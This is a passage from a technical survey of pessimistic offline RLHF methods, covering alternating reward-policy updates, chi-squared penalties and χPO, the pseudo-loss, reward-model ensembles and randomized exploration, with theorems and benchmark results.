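Simultaneous gradient steps of size $h$ give $x_{t+1}=x_t-hy_t$ and $y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_t$. Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+h^2$, so the players spiral outwards. With $h=0.1$, after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. If $y$ instead responds to the new value of $x$, the players circle the solution at a bounded distance for any $h<2$ but still do not converge.

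Several remedies provably work in this game:

- **Averaging with small steps.** The average of $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is exactly $(x_1-x_{T+1})/(hT)$. With $h=1/\sqrt T$, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of at most 1.65, so the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.
- **Exact replies by one player.** If $x$ must lie between −1 and 1 and is always the best reply to $y$, then $y$ moves towards zero by $h$ per step and stays within $h$ of it.
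- **Looking ahead.** The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step and then uses the gradient at the trial point to update the original point. Here $x^2+y^2$ shrinks by a factor of $1-h^2+h^4$ per step. With $h=0.1$, the distance falls to 0.7% of its initial value after 1,000 steps.
- **A curved penalty.** Subtracting $\tfrac m2y^2$ from $f$, with $m<2$, makes simultaneous steps converge whenever $h<m$. A KL penalty on the policy has a similar damping effect.

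The general versions of these results assume a payoff that is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing player. The RLHF game has this form when the players choose reward functions and response probabilities directly and the reward class is convex, but not when they choose the weights of two neural networks.

### Two learning speeds

ATAC, the relative-pessimism method for data with observed rewards, is an earlier version of the loop. In each round, it finds the least favourable value function, or critic, for the current policy, then improves the policy using an update with vanishing regret. It outputs a uniform mixture of the resulting policies, drawing one for each episode.

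Cheng and colleagues assume that the critic class contains the value function of every policy and is closed under the Bellman equation, at least approximately. If $\lambda$, the weight on consistency with the data, is of order $N^{2/3}$, the loss relative to a covered policy is of order $N^{-1/3}$ plus the average regret. A constrained version would reach $N^{-1/2}$, but they consider it impractical to implement. With exponential updates and a finite set of actions, reaching an optimization error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ critic fits.

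In each iteration, the practical version takes one gradient step on the critic and one on the policy, rather than fitting the critic to completion. The learning rates are $5\times10^{-4}$ for the critic and $5\times10^{-7}$ for the policy. Because the critic's rate is a thousand times larger, the critic should stay close to its best reply to the policy, approximating the exact loop. But this version uses Adam, which has no proven regret bound for neural networks.

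Cycling also appeared in practice. The implementation trains two critics for stability. When Cheng and colleagues trained the policy on the lower of the two critics' predictions, the policy's loss oscillated between the critics at small $\lambda$. They avoided this by using only one critic for the policy update.

### Folding the reward fit into the policy update

For language models, the exponential update is a problem because its normalizing constant sums over all responses. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, avoid it with DPO's change of variables. Their method, SPAC, uses the fact that after an exact update, $r_t=\frac1\tau\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ up to a shift for each prompt. Substituting this into the reward fit leaves one loss for the next policy:

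$$\mathcal L^{(t)}_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\frac\eta\tau\,\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The first term is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\beta=1/\tau$. The second term lowers the probability of the current policy's responses and raises the probability of the baseline's responses. Each round therefore consists of generating one new response per prompt and running a DPO-like fit.

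The theorem assumes coverage only of the optimal policy. If $\Pi$ is the policy class and the learned rewards are at most $R$ in size, the average policy loses at most a constant times

$$(C\kappa+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+R\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi^*)}{T}}.$$

The bound is linear in the coverage coefficient $C$, but only because the weight on the likelihood also depends on $C$, which nobody knows.

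Huang and colleagues include SPAC among the algorithms that developers cannot feasibly implement as the theory requires. One reason, visible in the theorem, is that the number of fits grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. For $R=1$ and a divergence of 100, the last term falls to 0.1 only after about 10,000 DPO-like fits, up to a constant.

The other is an unusual realizability assumption. SPAC has no separate reward class, so the rewards available in round $t$ are those of the form $\frac1\tau\log(\pi/\pi_t)$. For the true reward to be among them, the policy class must contain the policy proportional to $\pi_te^{\tau r^*}$ in every round. DPO needs this only for its fixed reference policy. Policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features have this property if their weights are unrestricted, but a network of fixed size generally does not.

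Ji and colleagues ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with about 20,000 comparisons per round. The likelihood weight in the theorem was large enough to risk numerical instability, so they passed the adversarial term through a log-sigmoid and used a weight of 1. The theorem doesn't cover this modified loss. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.10 to 64.47, compared with 61.95 for DPO.

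They also tested SPIN, which the method reduces to when the weight on the likelihood goes to zero. SPIN's score fell from 62.68 after one round to 60.57 after three, which suggests that fitting the comparisons helped. All runs used a single random seed.

### Penalizing distance from one fitted reward

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* fits the reward to the comparisons only once. Its method, APPO, is for tasks where people compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In each round, it looks for a reward that minimizes

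$$A_r(\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\Big|\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big]\Big|,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are unlabelled trajectories from the policy that collected the data. The policy then takes an exponential step. There is no confidence set to construct.

The absolute value makes the proof simple. Suppose no trajectory is more than $C_{\rm TR}$ times as likely under the optimal policy as in the data. A reward that lowers the optimal policy's advantage by some amount relative to $\hat r$ must differ from $\hat r$ by at least that amount divided by $C_{\rm TR}$, on average over the data. If $\lambda>C_{\rm TR}$, the penalty always exceeds the reduction in advantage.

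But developers do not know $C_{\rm TR}$, and it can be very large, as can the probability ratio for long responses. Doubling the probability of each of 25 actions makes the whole sequence about 34 million times more likely, while the experiments used a weight equivalent to $\lambda=33$.

When the dynamics are unknown, APPO searches over value functions instead of rewards. The Bellman equation assigns a reward to each value function, so the search can use the existing data without running the policy. The value function class must contain the value function of every candidate reward under every policy, and the true reward and dynamics must belong to their own classes.

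For tasks with $H$ steps and a finite action set $\mathcal A$, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes one reward fit, $H$ dynamics fits and on the order of $R^2H^2\log|\mathcal A|/\epsilon^2$ value-function fits. The number of comparisons grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, as for FREEHAND, but the number of unlabelled trajectories grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for FREEHAND. The loop needs more trajectories because the data must give accurate estimates for every policy it could produce. Each policy depends on all earlier value functions, so the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The guarantee is again for the average policy.

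### Best-of-n sampling as the policy

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* uses pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which avoids training a policy inside the loop. At each step, PET samples $n$ responses from a fixed model ($n=64$ in the experiments) and keeps the one with the highest reward under the current reward model. A gradient step then lowers the reward of that response relative to one from a reference policy, while also fitting the reward model to a batch of comparisons.

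Among best-of-$n$ policies, the one that selects responses by the current reward has the highest value under that reward. The policy is therefore always an exact best reply within this class, and the gradient can be computed with the selected response held fixed. PET needs one fine-tuning run instead of thousands of complete fits, though each step generates $n$ responses per prompt.

PET thus reverses the roles in the loop, since the policy is an exact best response and the reward model is updated gradually. The no-regret argument still holds with the roles reversed. If the reward updates have vanishing regret, the average of the best-of-$n$ policies approaches the max-min policy within their class and its mixtures. Gradient descent guarantees vanishing regret for a convex problem, but not for the weights of a neural network. PET also departs from this argument by keeping the final reward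 model instead of the average policy.

The paper's Theorem 3.3 concerns the min-max order: first choose the reward $\hat r$ whose best achievable penalized value is lowest, then use the best-of-$n$ policy $\hat\pi$ for it. But the proof uses the inequality

$$F(\hat\pi,\hat r)\le F(\hat\pi,r^*),$$

which requires $\hat r$ to be the least favourable reward for $\hat\pi$. Min-max optimality only gives $F(\hat\pi,\hat r)\le F(\pi^*_n,r^*)$, where $\pi^*_n$ is the best-of-$n$ policy for the true reward. The right-hand side can be larger than the proof needs. A compact convex reward class would close the gap if only one policy, among best-of-$n$ policies and their mixtures, were optimal for $\hat r$. The theorem assumes neither condition.

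Ties are a problem because minimizing the best achievable value tends to create them, like the tie between a and c in the running example. If the sampling model produces a and c equally often and ties are broken at random, best-of-64 sampling gives the same even split as before, and $\hat r$ is not the least favourable reward for that split.

After fine-tuning the reward, the paper trains a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. This worked well on its summarization task, but Theorem 3.3 covers only best-of-$n$ policies.

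### Preference models without rewards

Some methods learn a preference model, which predicts the winner of a comparison without giving either response a score. This allows cycles, where a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes pessimistic objectives that are provably robust to overoptimization with both reward and preference models. It also introduces two practical algorithms for optimizing these objectives, P3O and PRPO.

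Pessimism can guarantee less in this setting if the goal is a policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two preference models and a data distribution that covers such a policy well, with a probability ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the resulting policy loses to some opponent at least 53% of the time on average under at least one of the two models. Covering the best policy is not enough because the data may not show how that policy does against other responses.

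### Results on control benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, where scores near 0 correspond to random behaviour and scores near 100 to an expert. The table gives ATAC's median scores over ten runs, and the last column gives the best score among five earlier methods.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC, last policy | ATAC, best checkpoint | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
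| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 73.9 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.8 | 94.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 102.8 | 99.5 |
| Pen, expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 159.5 | 107.0 |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 17.5 | 31.8 | 17.9 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 38.8 |

The last policy is sometimes much worse than the best of the nine checkpoints, which is consistent with its lack of a guarantee. However, Cheng and colleagues chose the best checkpoint and tuned $\lambda$ by running policies in the simulator, which is not possible in a purely offline setting. They attribute the poor half-cheetah result to a fixed learning rate that was too low for convergence.

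These data include rewards, whereas the APPO experiments used comparisons, on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 comparisons, averaged over five runs. The middle column shows the most direct baseline, which uses the same kind of reward model as APPO but trains the policy with IQL, a standard offline method. The last column shows IQL with the true rewards.

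| Task | APPO | IQL, learned reward | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button behind wall | 64.3 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| Press button | 53.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 |
| Turn dial | 81.0 | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| Open drawer | 87.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Pull lever | 75.8 | 79.3 | 98.5 |
| Close box | 18.2 | 29.1 | 93.4 |
| Sweep into hole | 24.1 | 28.4 | 78.8 |
| Sweep | 26.8 | 87.0 | 98.3 |

APPO has the higher average, 54% against 49%, but does better on only three of the eight tasks. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages are 56% and 51%, and APPO does better on five tasks. On the sweeping task, its success rate falls to 17%.

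On two tasks, APPO beats IQL trained on the true reward. IQL faced no reward uncertainty there, so part of the difference must come from how the two methods train policies. The preference labels came from the true reward without noise, and pairs with similar rewards counted as ties. The experiments show that alternating updates can train competitive policies from comparisons, but they provide little evidence about how well APPO handles noisy human judgements.

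## Pessimism from standard regression, likelihood and planning steps

Alternating updates require refitting the reward model many times because the least favourable model changes with the policy. Several methods avoid searching for that model by calculating in advance how much to distrust each response, then solving one ordinary learning or planning problem.

### One call to a classifier

*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) does this for contextual bandits. The data are $N$ records, each with a context $x_i$, an action $y_i$ chosen by a known logging policy $\mu$, and a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1. Contexts and actions correspond to prompts and responses, but the data contain a loss for each recorded action instead of a comparison.

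The usual estimate of a policy's average loss is

$$\hat L(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

It is correct on average, but a single record of a rare action can change it a lot. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that they call the pseudo-loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\widehat{\rm PL}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x_i)}{\mu(y\mid x_i)}.$$

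Both terms are linear in the policy's probabilities. Minimizing $\hat L+\lambda\widehat{\rm PL}$ is therefore the same as choosing an action for each context when action $y$ costs

$$\frac{\ell_i}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\mathbf 1[y=y_i]+\frac{\lambda}{\mu(y\mid x_i)}.$$

This is cost-sensitive classification, a standard supervised-learning problem, and one call to an oracle for it solves the whole problem.

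Suppose there is one context and $\mu$ takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. In 100 records, these actions appear 90, 9 and 1 times, with average losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Without a penalty, the best action is C, based on one record. With $\lambda=0.005$, the penalized losses are 0.506, 0.456 and 0.500, so the best action is B.

The penalty works because, with high probability, $\hat L(\pi)+\lambda\widehat{\rm PL}(\pi)$ plus a constant is at least the true loss of every policy in the class $\Pi$. Minimizing it thus minimizes an upper bound on the loss, which is pessimism with the sign reversed. For the best $\lambda$, the learned policy's loss exceeds that of any policy $\pi$ in the class by at most a constant times

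$$\sqrt{\frac{{\rm PL}(\pi)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}N},$$

where ${\rm PL}(\pi)$ is the expected pseudo-loss and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $\mu$ gives any action. Nobody knows the best $\lambda$ in advance, so in practice one has to tune it.

The bound depends on the number of actions through ${\rm PL}(\pi)$. If $\mu$ is uniform over $K$ actions, every policy has a pseudo-loss of $K$. Even when $\mu$ is not uniform, its own pseudo-loss is $K$, although the data cover it perfectly. The bound is tolerable with 26 actions but useless with the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the classifier would need a cost for each of those responses.

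Wang and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems made from four classification datasets. It reduced the loss by a median of 11.7% relative to no pessimism and was worse in only 0.5% of conditions. A penalty based on the estimate's sample variance reduced the loss by a median of 19.1% where it could run. That penalty has a tighter guarantee, but it is not linear in the policy, so it doesn't reduce to classification and can't be used with policies that have no gradient. Their implementation was about ten times slower than the method's.

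### A lower bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to get a penalty that does not grow with the number of responses, which makes it better suited to language models. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses drawn independently from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and let $\hat r$ be the maximum-likelihood reward. As before, $D_{\hat r}(x,y,y')$ is its error on the reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. The likelihood fit controls $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square of this error over pairs from $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

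The error that matters for a policy $\pi$ is the one on pairs with $y$ from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Reweighting turns it into an average over the pairs that people judged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weight from the error:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}|D_{\hat r}|
&=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\,|D_{\hat r}|\right]\\
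&\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon
=\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal C(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)]$, averaged over prompts. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so it is 1 for the reference policy however many responses there are.

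With $\pi_{\rm ref}$ as the baseline, the true advantage of every policy is therefore at least

$$A_{\hat r}(\pi)-\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi)}\;\ge\;A_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathcal C(\pi)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for any $\beta>0$. The last term does not depend on the policy. So it is enough to fit one reward model and find the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $A_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathcal C(\pi)$, where $\beta$ now multiplies the coverage instead of the KL divergence.

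The guarantee follows by comparing $\hat\pi$ with a target. The reward model may underrate the target by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})}$, and it may overrate $\hat\pi$ by at most $\beta\,\mathcal C(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized value, $\mathcal C(\hat\pi)$ cancels and the loss is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})}+\beta\,\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

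The best $\beta$ makes this $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})}$. The reward class need not be convex, because no step of the argument averages two reward models or exchanges a maximum with a minimum.

### Chi-squared RLHF

The resulting algorithm, chi-squared RLHF, uses one likelihood fit and one planning call. Theorem B.1 of Huang and colleagues covers a version with two practical complications. The planner sees only a sample of $n_x$ unlabelled prompts, and its solution may fall short of the best penalized value by $\xi$. For a finite class of $M$ reward models, a finite policy class $\Pi$ and $\beta$ tuned to the target, the loss in true reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

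$$R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})\log(M/\delta)}{N}}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_x}}+\xi.$$

The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the penalized problem. The penalty also uses $\pi/(\pi_{\rm ref}+\eta\pi)$ in place of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$, which keeps the term at or below $1/\eta$. Without this bound, a few prompts with very large ratios could make the sampled penalty unreliable. With $\eta=\beta/(8R_{\max})$, $\beta=0.1$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is 80.

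If one sets $\beta$ without knowing $\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})$, the bound grows in proportion to $\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})}$. The same was true of the likelihood penalty.

For a single prompt, the optimal policy without smoothing is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{2\beta}\Big\},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio to the reference policy thus grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

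In the running example, a beat b in 70 of 100 comparisons and c beat b in 3 of 4. Both penalties have weight 0.1.

| Reference policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a 48%, b 50%, c 2% (as in the data) | a 67%, c 33% | a 94%, c 6% |
| Uniform | a 7%, c 93% | a 29%, c 71% |

The chi-squared penalty depends on the reference policy rather than the comparisons, so it protects against uncertainty only if the reference policy resembles the source of the data. When the reference policy matches the data, the penalty gives the same policy, to the nearest percent, as the exact max-min problem with a slack of 2. With a uniform reference policy, it penalizes a and c as if they were equally well tested, and c wins based on four comparisons.

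It also doesn't depend on how well the reward model generalizes. In the counterexample with two gambles, the earlier coverage coefficient $C$ was zero for "always $s$" because both reward models give it the same advantage, but $\mathcal C$ is 2. For language models the difference can be far larger. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathcal C(\pi)$ is at least $e^{K(\pi)}$, where $K(\pi)$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The ratio $\mathcal C/N$ therefore exceeds 1 once the divergence exceeds $\log N$, which is 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for targets beyond that divergence, even if the reward model is accurate there.

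### The changed link function

DPO's change of variables fails for the chi-squared penalty alone, because the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, as it does to b in the table, and its reward then cannot be recovered. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive. With the penalty $\beta[\tfrac12(\mathcal C(\pi)-1)+K(\pi)]$ and $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

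$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi(z)+\text{a shift depending on }x,\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) builds this into the likelihood. It uses the DPO loss with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm and clips the implied reward difference to $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$. A single DPO-like fit replaces both the likelihood fit and the planning call.

The extra $z$ matters only when the policy makes a response more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty can make a response at most 8.8 times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone. A gamble with a reference probability of 0.5% can therefore reach a probability of at most 4.4%, however wrong its reward is.

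Any policy is optimal for its own implied reward under the mixed penalty, so the proof for chi-squared RLHF carries over with the implied reward as $\hat r$. In Theorem 3.1, Huang and colleagues obtain the same dependence on $\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})$ and $N$, but they need an assumption about range: for every policy in the class and every two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$\Big|\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big|\le V_{\max}.$$

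The bound is proportional to $V_{\max}$, which also limits every policy's ratio to roughly $V_{\max}/\beta$. Removing the policies that violate this condition loses nothing, because the optimal policy for the true reward already satisfies it with $V_{\max}=2R_{\max}$. The same restriction fails for DPO because its optimal policy can have an exponentially large ratio.

For a neural network, though, nobody can check the condition on all pairs of responses, and clipping the loss on the training pairs does not enforce it on other pairs. Chi-squared RLHF avoids $V_{\max}$ because one can clip an explicit reward model.

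Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarization, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to the one in the dataset.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

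With standard settings, the two methods perform equally within the noise, but χPO deteriorates much less when training is too long or the penalty is too weak. The comparison favors χPO somewhat, because it had two additional settings chosen by a small search. One option in that search was to replace $z$ with its fourth root, which is easier to optimize but has a guarantee with a slower rate.

### Ensembles as a sampled confidence set

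If the source of the data is unknown, disagreement among reward models can substitute for a coverage penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways of combining their scores for each response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With $K$ reward models, each method requires $K$ likelihood fits and one planning call.

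Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these rules. Suppose an adversary can reweight the members but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new weights $q$ from the original weights $p$. The worst expected reward is then

$$\min_q\big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

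The adversary's best weights are proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, by the same derivation as for the optimal policy under a KL penalty but with the sign of the reward reversed. This soft minimum approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, it equals $m-v/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with weight $1/(2\beta)$.

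Suppose eight of ten members score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1.

| $\beta$ | Soft minimum | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because these have too few members to estimate more than a mean and a variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. But at $\beta=0.1$ the approximation is far below the lowest member's score. They also use the policy's KL weight for the adversary, which removes one setting to tune, though they note that the two weights need not be equal. With the small KL weights common in RLHF, equal weights make the adversary very strong.

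### Why a few similar members miss the worst case

An ensemble lowers a bad response's score only if some member already scores it low. In the running example, the log-likelihood has a single maximum, so five members trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points all learn advantages of 0.85 for a and 1.10 for c. Their minimum is the greedy reward, and the policy chooses c.

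Resampling the data for each member helps. When c's four comparisons are redrawn at random from the originals, c wins two or fewer 26% of the time. With five members, there is a 22% chance that all of them still rate c at 1.10 or more, in which case the minimum still favours c. With ten members, that chance falls to 5%.

Those figures are for one response, but optimization searches over a great many. If each of five members independently overrates 10% of bad responses, all five overrate one bad response in 100,000, and training against the minimum makes those responses more likely.

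Shared errors make this worse. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five independent errors is −1.16 on average. If the correlation between members is 0.9, the lowest error is on average only 0.37 below the shared part, so a shared error of +1 still leaves the response overrated by 0.63. Adding members would help only slowly, because they all have the same shared error. Real ensembles share some failures. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were correlated.

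Taking the minimum separately for each response, however, makes an ensemble more conservative, for the same reason per-response penalties were more conservative with linear rewards. An ensemble can thus be too cautious about ordinary responses and not cautious enough about the ones that matter.

### An ensemble with a guarantee

The earlier ensemble of DPO-style policies from Barla and colleagues takes the lowest probability that any member gives each response. Its members are more independent because each trains on separate data. Each member's DPO loss also requires a slightly smaller margin for a given win rate, which makes its implied reward differences more conservative.

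Their Theorem 3.3 covers finite numbers $|\mathcal X|$ of prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ of responses, with a separate parameter for every response. It uses $L=\lceil\tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)\rceil$ members. The loss in KL-penalized value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal C$ now compares the target with the unknown policy that generated the data. One needs to know neither that policy nor $\mathcal C(\pi_{\rm tar})$. For large $\beta$, a second bound that shrinks like $1/N$ can be better.

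The formula for $L$ fits a simple argument. If each member has at least a one-in-four chance of underestimating a given reward difference, the chance that all of them overestimate it is at most $(3/4)^L$, and $L$ must be large enough to make this small for every pair of responses at once. For one prompt, three responses and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires 19 members. In the running example, at least 15 of them would have no comparison involving c. More members make the minimum more reliable but leave each with less data, so Barla and colleagues conclude that $L$ should be as small as pessimism allows.

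The factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the theorem vacuous for language models, as the number of actions did for the pseudo-loss. The experiments also used far fewer members, two or three for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each member was a small set of extra weights on a shared network. The training responses came from other models, including GPT-4, so the guarantee for χPO did not apply. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, at its best epoch.

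| Starting model | Ensemble | χPO | DPO plus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

These scores come from a version that takes the minimum over members at each token, which is fast but lacks the theorem's guarantee. The exact version draws whole responses from one member and rejects some of them, and it takes longer when the members agree less. It had a higher win rate in a comparison on Llama. Neither version produces a single network that developers could train further.

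### Random rewards for exploration

Searching for an optimistic policy is NP-hard even for linear rewards. When developers can collect new comparisons, they can use randomness instead. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, draw a random reward near the current estimate and plan as if it were the true reward.

For linear rewards with a single-step task, draw

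$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta+\omega A^{-1/2}w,$$

where $w$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then has a random advantage with mean $\hat\theta\cdot g(\pi^*)$ and standard deviation $\omega\|g(\pi^*)\|_{A^{-1}}$. If the ellipsoid of radius $\omega$ contains the true weights, the true advantage is at most one standard deviation above this mean. The draw therefore overrates $\pi^*$, or at least does not underrate it, with probability at least 16%. In those rounds, the policy that is best for the draw has a sampled value at least as high as the true optimum, which is what a proof for optimistic exploration needs.

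In the graph example, finding the most optimistic policy meant solving the maximum cut problem, but planning for a random draw only requires picking the response with the higher sampled reward at each prompt. However, because planning happens after the draw, the chosen policy may exploit the noise in all $d$ directions, and its value can be overestimated by about $\sqrt d$ times as much as under an ellipsoid bonus.

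Suppose c has won two of its four comparisons with b. If we sample from the approximate normal distribution around the estimates, with no extra widening and no KL penalty, c ranks first in about 20% of draws. In this case, gradient descent on the optimistic loss stopped at "always a" and would rarely have tested c.

Wu and Sun give a polynomial-time method for multi-step tasks with linear structure and prove that its regret is near-optimal. The method saves labels by asking for a comparison only when random draws of the reward differ enough on the pair. For nonlinear classes, they bound regret on average over a prior and assume an oracle that samples from the posterior. Such sampling is hard to do accurately for a large network.

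A single draw does not provide a pessimistic reward on a fixed dataset, because it is as likely to raise a response's estimated reward as to lower it. Pessimism would require taking the minimum over many draws, which is again an ensemble.

### Calls, assumptions and guarantees

| Method | Oracle calls | Main requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-loss | One classification | Observed losses; known logging policy | Competes with covered policies; worsens with the number of actions |
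| Chi-squared RLHF | One likelihood fit, one planning call | Comparisons from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | Single-policy, any reward class containing the truth |
| χPO | One DPO-like fit | As above, plus bounded implied rewards | Single-policy, any policy class containing the penalized optimum |
| Minimum over $K$ rewards | $K$ likelihood fits, one planning call | A member that scores each overrated response low | None in general |
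| Ensemble of Barla and colleagues | $L$ DPO-like fits, repeated sampling in use | A separate parameter for each response | Single-policy, with the data source unknown |
| Random rewards | A fit, a draw and a planning call per round | New comparisons; linear structure | Near-optimal regret, for exploration only |

All the offline methods need far fewer fits than the thousands that the alternating updates require in theory. But a planning call is harder in some methods than in others. The planner in chi-squared RLHF must estimate an average of whole-response probability ratios, which a few samples can dominate, while the planner for an ensemble optimizes an ordinary reward.

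Chi-squared RLHF and χPO have the strongest guarantees and need the least computation when developers collect comparisons from the model they are about to train. Many public datasets contain other models' responses. For those, evidence from Llama and Mistral suggests that an ensemble is safer, although no theorem for ensembles applies to neural networks. Barla and colleagues describe it as an open problem to find a DPO-like method that has a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown.

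## Setting the penalty weight and testing for overoptimization

Nearly every method so far has a number that sets the weight of caution relative to fit. Papers define this number differently, so the same value can produce strong pessimism in one implementation and almost none in another.

### Putting the weights on one scale

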